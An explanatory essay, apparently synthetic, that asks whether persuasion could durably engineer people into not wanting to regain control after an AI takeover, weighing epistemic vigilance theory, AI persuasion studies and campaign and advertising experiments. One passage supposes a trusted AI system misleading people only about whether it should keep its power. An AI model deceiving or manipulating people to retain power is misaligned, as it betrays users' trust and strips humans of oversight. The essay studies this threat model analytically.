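# The limits of persuasion and whether human desires can be durably engineered

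## What it would mean to engineer a desire durably

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, favours or does by communicating with them, without force or payment. Psychologists, political scientists and historians have long studied it in advertising, elections, propaganda and religious conversion. More recently it has become a concern in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI might cause serious harm. Some writers in the field imagine a future in which people have lost control of their own affairs, either to AI systems or to a few humans who command them. Could persuasion then stop people from ever wanting that control back?

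Whether desires can be engineered durably affects whether a loss of human control would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on machines or a temporary handover of decisions does not meet that definition, and the paper argues that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence. People who still wanted control could try to restore it by voting, striking, organising or waiting for an opportunity. If nobody wanted it, any remaining legal or physical means of restoring it would go unused.

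The worry that people's desires could be engineered is older than AI. The social theorist Steven Lukes asked whether the supreme exercise of power is not to "get others to have the desires you want them to have" (quoted from his book on power in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power*, 2013). In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) applies the idea to AI systems, which might steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what humans prefer and believe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) calls the bad outcome an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives intact but is stuck in a terrible form. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he sorts such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them: nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and most or all want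 a desired one. The question here is whether persuasion could produce a desired dystopia among people who would otherwise want to escape it.

Ord's dystopias are cases of lock-in, a state in which a civilisation's values or institutions become extremely unlikely to change (writers dispute the exact definition). Lock-in does not require persuasion. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a dominant institution that runs on loyal AI systems and can easily watch and suppress any rival. The population's wishes would hardly matter under such an institution. Persuasion matters most where humans could still take power back if enough of them tried.

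### Belief, attitude, behaviour and desire

A man believes that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but his behaviour is to smoke fifteen a day. His attitude to smoking is how far he favours or opposes it. Researchers usually measure attitudes with ratings, and he rates smoking 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. From here on, a desire means a lasting motive that moves a person to act, as distinct from an opinion stated in a survey. The man has at least two desires, one for the next cigarette and one to quit.

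A leaflet might correct a smoker's belief about the risks without weakening his craving. An office smoking ban would change his behaviour during working hours and nothing else. A friend could persuade him over dinner to lower his rating from 2 to 1, but he would still go outside to smoke afterwards.

National figures on smoking show the same gaps between wanting, trying and succeeding. *Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, used a US government household survey of 27,651 adults. In 2022, 67.7% of those who smoked wanted to quit, 53.3% had tried within the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. Age groups in which more smokers wanted to quit did not always have more who tried. Among smokers aged 45 to 64, 69.9% wanted to quit and 47.5% had tried. Among those aged 18 to 24, 56.5% wanted to and 74.4% had tried, partly because the count of attempts includes people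 who had since succeeded. The 56.5% estimate is imprecise (its 95% interval runs from 43% to 69%), and all of these figures are self-reported. Nicotine is also addictive in a way that self-government presumably isn't. Still, what people say they want in a survey is plainly a poor guide to what they will do.

Experiments on persuasion have found a similar gap. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 14,779 UK adults talked with AI models for about seven minutes on average. Some of the models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, while a control group talked with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, and they also changed people's ratings of the petition. But the versions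 of the AI persuader that changed ratings most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in one study and 0.18 across the eight in the other, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

Fifteen and eight data points are few, and the eight versions all did about equally well at winning signatures, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Ratings changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who had. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the conversations mostly gave existing sympathisers an occasion to act on a wish they already had, which is far from giving them a new one.

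People who fear a harsh government may also publicly express wants or opinions they do not privately hold, which is called preference falsification. A crowd cheering its rulers is therefore weak evidence of what the crowd wants.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as a subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny. A ruler trying to end a desire would have no reason to use only rational persuasion, so evidence on manipulation is also relevant, as is evidence on upbringing and social surroundings. Drugs, brain implants and providing goods to keep people content are different mechanisms and fall outside the question.

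### The motive to regain power

To sort the evidence, the motive to regain power can be divided into four parts: valuing self-rule, recognizing that one lacks it, believing it can be regained, and being willing to make the sacrifices that regaining it requires. This division does not come from an established psychological scale. Self-rule here means roughly what Sienicki and Sienicki call meaningful agency, people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. It does not require anyone to supervise every machine.

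A persuader might target any one of the parts. Valuing self-rule is the deepest of them, and there is some reason to think it varies between cultures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of human flourishing would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. This is a remark in a footnote, not a measurement. It also concerns individual freedom, and a people can care little about that and still resent foreign rule.

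People could fail to notice that they lack self-rule even if no one were persuading them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could gradually displace people from the economy, culture and government, without any takeover, while growth and apparent prosperity hide the shift. Elections might continue but decide little. Someone who wanted to keep people in that condition would only need to reassure them.

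Whether people think they can regain self-rule depends on what they believe about the opposition's chances, what others privately think, and whether any alternative exists. Seeing an alternative may matter a good deal. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Bryan Caplan holds that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies outside it. A persuader who controlled the whole world's information could keep people from seeing such alternatives.

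Most ordinary wishes fail because people are not ready to make the sacrifices involved, as the smoking figures suggest. Experiments also test this readiness less than any other part of a desire. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions in their studies as relatively low-cost, and signing a petition demands far less than risking prison.

Acting on the motive takes all four parts, so no more people can have the whole motive than have its scarcest part. If 90% of a population valued self-rule but only 20% thought it recoverable, at most 20% would be moved to act. A persuader can therefore prevent action by attacking whichever part is weakest, but only an attack on valuing self-rule would remove the desire itself. Attacks on the other parts suppress it. A woman who has come to believe that resistance is hopeless still wants self-rule, and one piece of good news may be enough to restore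 her motive to act. Someone who hasn't noticed the loss of self-rule also still wants it, and may act on learning that it is gone. The persuader therefore has to keep the desire suppressed despite whatever people later learn.

### Four tests of durability

A desire should count as durably engineered only if the influence on it has a large effect, lasts, reaches the whole population, and carries over to the next generation.

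Suppose an automated manager runs a town, and 2,000 residents join a study. Half of them, chosen at random, hear a talk arguing that residents no longer need the right to vote the manager out. The other half, the control group, hear a talk about gardening. Immediately afterwards, 80% of the control group and 70% of those who heard the persuasive talk say they want to keep the vote, so the talk has lowered support by 10 percentage points. A month later the figures are 78% and 74%, so 4 points of the effect remain. The persistence share, the fraction of an immediate effect that researchers can still measure at a later date, is 4 divided by 10, or 40%.

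The control group is needed because opinions can change without the talk. Support for the vote in that group fell by 2 points over the month, perhaps because of something in the news, and without the group a researcher would have attributed that change to the talk. The coin toss makes it likely that the two groups were alike at the start.

The share of an effect that remains at one date does not show how the effect will change later. If the effect keeps shrinking at the same rate, less than one point will remain after three months. If it has leveled off, the 4 points may last for years. Only further follow-up can show which is happening, and durability depends mostly on which it is.

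A ruler could repeat the talk. If each monthly talk added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived to the next one, the total would level off at about 17 points, where each month's loss would cancel the gain. This assumes that every talk adds the same amount, though repetition could bore people or compound the effect. The ruler would have to keep giving the talks to maintain the opinion, which would fade if they stopped.

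Coverage concerns the people who remain unpersuaded. The talk succeeded by ordinary standards, but 70% of its hearers still wanted the vote. How many people a persuader must change depends on how many it would take to win power back. If that takes a majority at the polls, turning half the population is enough. If a few thousand determined people could win it back, the persuader needs nearly everyone, and the hardest to persuade may well be the ones who would organise the rest. An average effect gives no information about these holdouts.

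A durably engineered desire would also have to pass from parents to children. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) lists the failure of successive generations to inherit their forebears' values among the main reasons societies have kept changing. It predicts that future technology could remove this obstacle by letting people choose the preferences of the AI minds they build and eventually of their own offspring. Persuasion, by contrast, can work only through upbringing, schooling and surroundings. It is uncertain how much generational turnover has driven change in the past. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Caplan's view that leadership succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both concern rulers,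 not whether the people they govern pass on their desires.

Even small losses between generations add up. If nine in ten children of contented parents inherited their contentment, and nothing else influenced them, 35% of the population would still have it after ten generations. *AGI and Lock-in* counts a global lock-in of values only if it lasts at least millions of years, and a million years is about 40,000 generations. A value passed on imperfectly would not survive that long unaided, so some person or system would have to persuade each generation again.

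### What the evidence can show

No single kind of study covers all four tests. Research on epistemic vigilance, the mental checks people use to decide whom to trust and what to accept, offers a theory of why large effects might be rare, but the size of the effects has to be measured. The best sources for that are randomised field experiments on campaigns, advertising and media, which have control groups and sometimes follow people long enough to yield a persistence share. But people in these experiments can still ignore the message and hear the other side.

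Historical records cover persuaders who had far more control. Chinese thought reform was a Communist programme of confession, group criticism and study that controlled a person's whole surroundings, and its critics called it brainwashing. Because it combined persuasion with captivity and threats and had no control group, its records show what became of people afterwards better than they isolate the effect of persuasion. High-control religious groups provide years of data on how many members stay and, where children grow up in the group, on transmission. States that tried to remake their people supply the main evidence on coverage, and sometimes a border or a date divides otherwise similar populations closely enough to approximate random assignment. Research on basic human motives bears more narrowly on whether influence can remove the value people place on self-rule.

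The AI experiments are the newest evidence and the strongest on the size of the effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, compared AI with professional canvassers on changing attitudes and, separately, on raising real donations to charity. Trials lasting weeks provide some evidence on persistence. The AI experiments are weak evidence on coverage, because Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to engage, and they warn that such attention may be hard to get outside a paid survey. Nobody has yet grown up from infancy with a persuasive AI, so the only evidence on transmission comes from older and cruder persuaders. Whether a superhuman persuader would do better can be argued but has not been tested.

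## The theory that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people have good evolved defences against harmful messages and are, if anything, too stubborn. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, he described two versions of the opposite view, long held by political thinkers, that the masses are easy to fool. He rejects both. Conservative writers since ancient Greece have used this view against democracy, arguing that gullible voters would follow the first demagogue to come along. Writers on the left have used it to explain why oppressed people do not rebel: they have supposedly absorbed the ruling class's ideology. The left-wing version is close to the fear that a population could come to want its own loss of control. If Mercier is right, a ruler would find it very hard to talk a whole population out of wanting self-rule.

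### Why listening has to pay

The argument starts from animal signals. In the 1970s and 1980s the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague pointed out that communication lasts only if both sender and receiver gain from it on average. Senders who gained nothing would evolve to stop signalling, and receivers who got mostly noise or harm would evolve to ignore the signals. Humans have gone on communicating, and rely on it far more than any other great ape, even though speakers often stand to gain by misleading. So listeners must have some way of discounting messages that would harm them.

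Suppose a listener hears 100 messages, 70 helpful and 30 harmful. She gains 1 point for each helpful message she believes and loses 3 for each harmful one. If she believes everything, she gains 70 points and loses 90, so she would do better to ignore everyone. Now suppose she can tell the messages apart a little, and rejects 20 of the harmful ones along with 10 of the helpful ones. She gains 60 points and loses 30, so she does better by listening than by ignoring everyone.

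Mercier's favourite examples involve communication between enemies. Some gazelles, faced with a pack of wild dogs, jump up and down, which biologists call stotting. Sick, old or injured gazelles cannot do this, so stotting is good evidence that a gazelle would outrun the pack. The dogs can believe the signal and avoid a wasted chase. A foetus and its mother have far more interests in common, yet they fail to communicate about food. The foetus releases hormones to draw more from the mother, and she releases hormones to limit what it takes. Because the foetus has no honest way to signal how much it needs, both produce huge amounts of hormones, and the mother gives about as much as she would have given anyway.

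Mercier thinks that humans began suspicious and became more open as they got better at judging what to accept, rather than beginning gullible and growing suspicious. A chimpanzee will generally ignore a human who points to show it where something is, and if our ancestors were similar, they were suspicious too. On this view, people who are tired or distracted should default to not changing their minds, and he says this is supported by research.

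The argument's weak point is the phrase "on average". The listener in the example still believes ten harmful messages, and the argument allows any one of them to be disastrous, as long as disasters were rare enough in the past not to outweigh the everyday gains. Defences could keep conversation worthwhile for thousands of generations and still fail against a new kind of persuader.

### What people check

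*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. Mercier, a co-author, later called this open vigilance, to stress that its main use is to let people accept more of what others tell them. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone is half-watching where everyone else is going.

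Listeners check whether a message fits what they already believe. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so the check takes little extra effort. If the message conflicts with a belief, the listener's response depends on how firm the belief is and who is speaking. Listeners won't believe a drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner. If a listener guesses that Gil is about 22 and he says he is 29, she corrects her guess, because he knows his own age. If her friend Lucy instead says he is in his early thirties, she must lose some confidence either in Lucy or in her own estimate.

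People also judge a source's competence and goodwill. A source can have one without the other, and both vary with the topic. In the paper's example, one might trust Joan about Japanese prints but trust her less when she is selling one. Three-year-olds already favour informants who are kind and who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will tell them something false.

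But people are bad at catching lies from a speaker's manner. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which even trained observers did poorly, and in which adults struggled to detect the lies of three-year-olds. It also takes effort to track whom to trust on which subjects, and people commonly settle for a general impression, which they can form very quickly. In one experiment, people judged the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and their judgements correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had as long as they liked. So this check depends on how well the listener knows the speaker's interests and record.

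An argument can persuade people of something they doubt, even if they wouldn't take the speaker's word for it. For example, Andy doubts that Steve has a girlfriend, and Barbara mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy doesn't have to trust Barbara about the girlfriend, because he can see for himself that the visits suggest one. Mercier points to laboratory puzzles that most people get wrong with great confidence, but a good argument changes their minds quite easily. However, those puzzles have provable answers, and political questions seldom do.

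The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had concluded, more gloomily, that people accept whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards, if at all. Their participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly giving the meaning of Hopi words, and then saw a signal marking each sentence true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care whether the sentences were true. When another team repeated the design with sentences whose falsity would matter, such as one calling Patrick a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared. This supports the view that people have a general capacity for vigilance, but it also means that they are less vigilant about messages that seem to have nothing to do with them.

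### Which way people err

In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), Mercier reviewed the evidence from psychology and social science and rejected the view that humans are strongly gullible. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues more broadly that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. He also claims that people err more often by rejecting truths than by accepting falsehoods.

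Some of the support comes from estimation tasks. If people estimate the length of the Nile and then see the estimate of someone equally well informed, they ought to move about halfway towards it, but Mercier told 80,000 Hours that they move about a third of the way. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, by Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, likewise starts from the finding that people with nothing else to go on give their own opinion more weight than other people's. Mercier explains this by saying that the harm from misplaced trust is easier to see than the harm from misplaced distrust. A man who refuses to lend his neighbour a drill may never notice that he has lost a neighbour who might have lent him a ladder next year.

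Mercier's other argument is weaker. He observes that people who refuse vaccines or believe in stolen elections have all heard the correct version somewhere, and concludes that their main mistake was rejecting it. But anyone who has heard both sides and believes the false one has both accepted a falsehood and rejected a truth, so these cases can't show which error is more common.

The plausibility check compares a new message with what the listener already thinks, so the resulting stubbornness should also protect false beliefs as well as true ones. People who have never valued self-rule should be able to resist a campaign for it, just as people who value it should be able to resist a campaign against it.

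### Odd beliefs and propaganda

Mercier explains why many people say that the earth is flat or that a secret cabal runs the government by distinguishing two kinds of belief. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony and guide action, while people may hold reflective beliefs just as confidently without acting on them. An employee who has watched her boss shred documents is frightened and keeps quiet, whereas someone who believes that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks will say so in public, apparently without fearing that the agency might retaliate. Mercier also bets that a flat-earther would be shocked to run into the wall of ice that supposedly surrounds the earth.

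Mercier argues that reflective beliefs can bring social benefits, such as company, a feeling of superior knowledge, or a way to prove loyalty by saying something that outsiders find ridiculous. He thinks the North Korean official who announced that the former leader Kim Jong-il could teleport was trying to outdo other courtiers in flattery. Other mistaken practices spread without persuasion because they feel right. Perhaps a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, most without having heard of the Greek and Roman physicians whose theories supposedly spread it.

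On this account, propaganda mostly reaches people who already agree with it. Harkness (2020), reviewing the book for UnHerd, summarises the historical claim: successful demagogues rode ideas that their audiences already held, or ruled by repression and used propaganda more to signal power than to persuade. Mercier says that fake news makes up 2% or 3% at most of the news on social networks, and that the people who read most of it were already politically extreme. He says that when Russians supported the invasion of Ukraine, the state had succeeded mainly in keeping foreign media from changing people's minds, and people kept their existing low opinion of Ukraine. He gives no measurements to support this interpretation, but if it is right, a government that controls what people hear can preserve a convenient opinion without having to create it.

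The theory risks explaining too much. If nobody acts on a strange belief, it counts as reflective, and if people do act on it, they must have found it intuitive or enjoyed the company. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, tried to rule out these explanations by asking for beliefs that many people were persuaded of, acted on to their own detriment and could have checked in an afternoon. One of his examples was multilevel marketing, in which sellers buy a company's products, recruit their friends to sell more, and nearly all lose money. Mercier supposed that many of them enjoy the selling and lose little, but said he didn't know the data. He also said he had never found a great explanation for the popularity of homoeopathy in France.

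Mercier's own account raises a more serious difficulty. He says that people are less vigilant about beliefs that have no consequences for them. Political beliefs are often like that, because one voter's mistake changes almost nothing for that voter. Mercier accepts that many such mistakes may have added up in the fear of nuclear power, since countries closed reactors, burned coal instead, and thousands of people died. Beliefs about whether humanity could still take back control from its machines are of the same kind. Being wrong would have no consequences for any one person on any given day, so people may have little reason to check.

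### Deception and the modern environment

The checks evolved among small groups of people who knew one another, so they may work less well now that most of what people hear comes from strangers who are paid to say it. Mercier himself raises this objection, which he calls adaptive lag and others call evolutionary mismatch. Wiblin put it to him by comparing the checks to our sense of taste, which led our ancestors to a healthy diet but can mislead us now that food scientists have invented products like nacho-cheese crisps.

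Mercier replied that the damage is smaller than one might expect. Given unlimited cheap calories, even overweight people exceed their needs by only about 10%. He thinks information is similar: people sometimes believe rubbish, but when they face many claims they can't verify, they mostly stop listening. A reader might find the point about information more convincing than the one about food, since a daily surplus of 10% is how people become overweight.

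 Small errors of belief could accumulate in the same way.

In Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, an anthropologist agrees that people are not gullible but doesn't think this makes deception rare. Mercier opens the book under review by telling how a man posing as a doctor talked him out of twenty euros. He also describes Samuel Thompson, who around 1850 greeted strangers in New York and Philadelphia as old acquaintances, asked whether they trusted him with their watches, and walked off with them. Mercier explains that the victims feared the embarrassment of calling a respectable-looking man a fraud. The reviewer replies that such conventions exist everywhere, as do people willing to exploit them.

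The reviewer's longer-lived examples are more relevant to durability. Among the Mande of West Africa, blacksmith clans encourage their neighbours to believe that the clans have occult powers, and generally believe it themselves. The anthropologist Manvir Singh argues that shamans compete to convince onlookers that they can influence illness or weather, which leads to ever more elaborate performances. On this view, vigilance has made deceivers more skilled. The review also argues that if people reject what doesn't fit their views, as Mercier finds, they are credulous about what does, and a deceiver can use that. Neither side counts how often deception succeeds, so it remains unsettled whether it is rare or common. But the blacksmiths are a fair counterexample to the idea that self-serving claims soon collapse.

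Other critics think vigilance is only part of how belief works. The philosophy paper *Belief* argues that people are remarkably gullible but can still reject implausible or dubious claims, and that belief should not be reduced to vigilance. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* examines groups of believers who shut out dissenters, and how normally vigilant people come to abandon their caution.

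### Whether the guard covers desires

Sperber and colleagues define vigilance as a guard against the risk of being misinformed, but a desire can't be false in the way a belief can. If a ruler tells people that they still hold power when they don't, they can look for evidence. If the ruler's schools and entertainers make politics seem tedious and faintly embarrassing, there may be no claim to check. Two of the four parts of the motive to regain power, seeing that one lacks self-rule and thinking it can be recovered, are beliefs that vigilance should protect to some degree. The other two, valuing self-rule and being ready to make sacrifices for it, are not beliefs, though beliefs about the likely sacrifices affect that readiness.

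The evolutionary argument could also apply to desires. An ancestor whose desires any neighbour could change would have fared at least as badly as one who believed every lie, so people probably have some protection for their desires too. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments on children, puzzles and the Nile do not test it.

Mercier's own examples suggest that behaviour can change in ways that bypass the checks. When Wiblin suggested that the makers of gambling machines had found a bug in the human brain, Mercier agreed that this might be manipulation, but of mechanisms other than those in his book. Gamblers don't need to be persuaded to go to a casino. Mercier also cites sociologists who found that religious converts usually join a group because they like the people or the activities, and adopt its doctrines later. He concludes that refuting the doctrine does little to get someone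 out, and that offering the same status and fellowship elsewhere works better. A ruler who controlled people's surroundings could use the same knowledge to keep them in a group.

Mercier accepts that deep attitudes can change. Support for gay marriage grew in Western countries over about 40 years, partly because younger generations replaced older ones, but also because many individuals changed their minds. He thinks they did so because the issue stayed prominent for a long time and they heard arguments from family, friends and colleagues, though he admits that nobody really knows. He doubts that anyone could reproduce this at scale on an issue of their choosing.

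### A source that has earned trust

A source that has answered people's questions well for years already has their trust, while a con man has to win it in minutes. By Mercier's own account, people have good reason to trust such a source. If a friend repairs your computer, it makes sense to ask her about the next fault. Sperber and colleagues make a similar point about Google, which people rely on without knowing how it ranks pages because they have seen it work. They add that users still treat the results tentatively and can check what they find.

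Past usefulness is evidence of competence, but only weak evidence of goodwill where interests conflict. Joan may be right about every print in the museum and still mislead a buyer about the one she is selling. An AI system that gave excellent advice on tax, medicine and cooking could mislead people only about whether it should keep its power, and its record on other subjects would not help them detect this. People who judge it by a general impression would be especially easy to mislead.

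Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest how far a respected institution can lead people. A scientist at Yale told participants to give a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks. Wiblin, citing Mercier's book, says that about a quarter of the participants who didn't suspect a trick went to the highest voltage. Mercier stresses that the scientist had to argue with people, who resisted bare orders, and that Yale's prestige was a reasonable cue to trust him. The trouble is that people would also have good reason to trust a persuader with an excellent reputation.

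Mercier's replies about AI in the interview, which predates the experiments of 2025 and 2026, mostly concern people's limited attention. He argues that the internet already holds more articles than anyone can read, so a thousand more would change little, and that a brilliant book by an AI would still find few readers. He concedes that AI might add something by personalising arguments. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, would persuade more people if he could answer each reader's objections. But Mercier says readers have little time, and an argument made for one person is hard to pass on to friends, which is how much persuasion spreads. He also says he knows little about language models and might be underestimating them.

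The attention argument applies well to a propagandist who must interrupt people, but less well to an assistant that they consult every day for their own purposes. His other defence is reputation. A newspaper that prints falsehoods loses readers because its rivals expose it, and someone faces consequences for the mistake. This depends on there being rivals, a condition he acknowledges when he says that the demand for truth will be met if governments don't stop institutions from meeting it. He agreed with Wiblin that people would stop changing their minds if they had no trustworthy sources. That would make them hard to convert, but an opposition would also struggle to rally them.

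Wiblin was least sure about children who grow up surrounded by AI-generated material. Mercier answered that people have lived with faked photographs for generations and still believe a picture in a reputable newspaper. This addresses forgery better than it addresses upbringing, where a weakness Mercier had named earlier matters more. People fail to notice when many informants share one source. A child in a traditional society hears the same taboos from parents, uncles and neighbours and treats each as separate confirmation, although they all learned the taboos from the previous generation. Sperber and colleagues also concede that the mechanisms people use to judge what they are told do not stop mistaken ideas and empty creeds from spreading through whole populations. If parents, teachers and friends all took their view of politics from one trusted AI system, a child would have the usual reasons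 to believe them, and would then tend to reject whatever didn't fit.

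## Field experiments on campaigns, advertising and media

Mercier's claim that mass persuasion usually fails is partly a claim about the size of its effects. Researchers have measured these effects in many field experiments, which send real messages to randomly chosen voters or viewers. Most of the effects they found are small, and many fade. This may be partly because most of the experiments took place in the United States, where people can hear several sides of an argument.

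### Campaigns and voters

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, reviewed 40 field experiments and similar studies of letters, phone calls, doorstep visits, and television and online advertising in American campaigns. Contact within two months of a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

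Few earlier studies had measured the effect of face-to-face conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to people's doors. Working America first invited voters by post to take an online survey with dozens of questions on politics and society, which made them unlikely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then called and either argued for a candidate or delivered a placebo message. The comparison covered only people who came to the door, since canvassers couldn't persuade anyone else. In the final two months of the 2016 campaign, voters who heard the argument were about a quarter of a point less favourable to the candidate than the placebo group, a difference well within the margin of error.

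The canvassers were competent. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week after the visits. It also raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points, more than such visits usually achieve.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested television advertisements during the 2016 presidential race. In each of 29 weeks they showed current campaign advertisements to some members of a representative sample and a car insurance advertisement to others, then asked everyone about the candidates. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which is not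 statistically distinguishable from zero.

A small average could hide large effects if persuasion works only when the right message reaches the right person. Coppock and colleagues looked for such effects and found little sign of them. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. They estimated that the standard deviation of effects on voting across experiments was about 2 points, so even an unusually good advertisement would probably have moved the vote by less than 5 points. They did not test whether personality or interest in politics made a difference.

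Working America had some success in finding persuadable voters. It ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to see which voters responded, then sent its canvassers to similar voters. Kalla and Broockman report in a research brief that in one state this method won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, past experience and intuition. The method found persuadable voters only in some elections, and the evidence that it worked comes from comparisons over time, which rest on stronger assumptions than randomised trials. Still, the results suggest that persuaders who keep testing may achieve larger effects than average.

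Most of these studies rely on survey responses. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) instead randomised which precincts received online advertisements, shown more than 1.1 million times in total, and measured votes. The effect on the Democratic vote share was again small.

### Brand advertising

Companies have more practice at persuasion than most campaigns, and they can count sales. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 brands of packaged consumer goods in the United States. The researchers could not assign advertisements at random, but firms buy most television slots in bulk and well in advance, so the number of advertisements a city sees in a given week depends partly on which slots were available. After adjusting for season, place and national trends, the researchers compared sales in weeks and places with more and less advertising.

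Shapiro and colleagues measured the effect of advertising as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales from a 1% increase in advertising. The median was 0.014, so a typical brand that advertised 10% more would sell about 0.14% more, counting purchases over the following year. For two thirds of the brands, the estimate was not distinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published research had reported average elasticities above 0.15, about ten times as large. Shapiro and colleagues suspect the difference is partly because studies that find large effects are more likely to be published.

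More than 80% of the brands lost money on a given week's advertising, with the advertising in all other weeks held constant. Only about a third seem to have made money from their whole schedule, though that estimate is uncertain. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers have mistaken beliefs about advertising, and that others avoid testing it because a bad result could hurt their careers. Spending a lot on persuasion is therefore poor evidence that it works.

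These are mostly brands that shoppers already know, so the results concern the choice between brands far more than the desire for the product. A shopper who ignores a soap advertisement may still have learned from advertising what soap is for.

### How fast the effects fade

In January 2006, the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry let researchers randomly choose when its television advertisements would start, and how many would run, in 18 of the state's media markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes this as the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. It used about $2 million of airtime, and interviewers phoned voters every day to ask whom they preferred. Perry's standing rose by 4.73 points in the weeks when the advertisements aired, according to *The Persuasive Effects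 of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. In the week after, the effect was -0.17 points.

Kalla and Broockman collected other cases in which researchers returned to the same voters. The table gives effects in percentage points, and the canvassing figures are approximate conversions from a combined score.

| Campaign | Soon after contact | Later |
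|---|---|---|
| Television, Texas governor, 2006 | 4.7 | -0.2, one week later |
| Mailers, state legislature | 3.0 | -0.7, closer to election day |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 6 | 0, election day |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | 6 | 2, after the election |
| Canvassing, Philadelphia primary, 2015 | 11 | 9, last week of the campaign |

The persistence share is close to zero for the first three campaigns, about a third in Washington and about four fifths in Philadelphia. The last two shares are very imprecise. The later Philadelphia estimate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the effect there could have disappeared or not faded at all.

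Some attitude changes last longer. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces. Readers moved about half a point towards the writer's view on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Their views on other issues barely changed. An opinion piece gives readers an argument they may remember when they next think about the subject, whereas Perry's advertisement mostly offered landscapes and pride in Texas.

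### What competing messages do

Kalla and Broockman think campaigns persuade people by telling them something new or reminding them of something they already know. Both become harder as a general election approaches, because voters have already absorbed as much as they care to from the news and most can decide how to vote from the candidates' party labels. The same mailers and canvassing that changed minds months before an election usually had no effect, even immediately afterward, when campaigns used them close to it.

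Campaigns did better where there were no party labels. The average effect was 3.2 points on ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a proposal, and 4.5 points in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, although the interval for primaries includes zero. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers also handed out leaflets on two other races. The leaflets seem to have raised support by about 9 points in a nonpartisan race for the state Supreme Court, and by 3 or 4 points in the partisan race for governor, where the effect was not clearly different from zero.

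The experiments would have detected large campaign effects even if rival campaigns cancelled each other out overall, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the trial can't respond only to the ones a canvasser has visited. But rivals and the news can reach both visited and unvisited voters. By election day, people the canvasser never persuaded may have heard the same arguments elsewhere, and those the canvasser did persuade have heard the replies.

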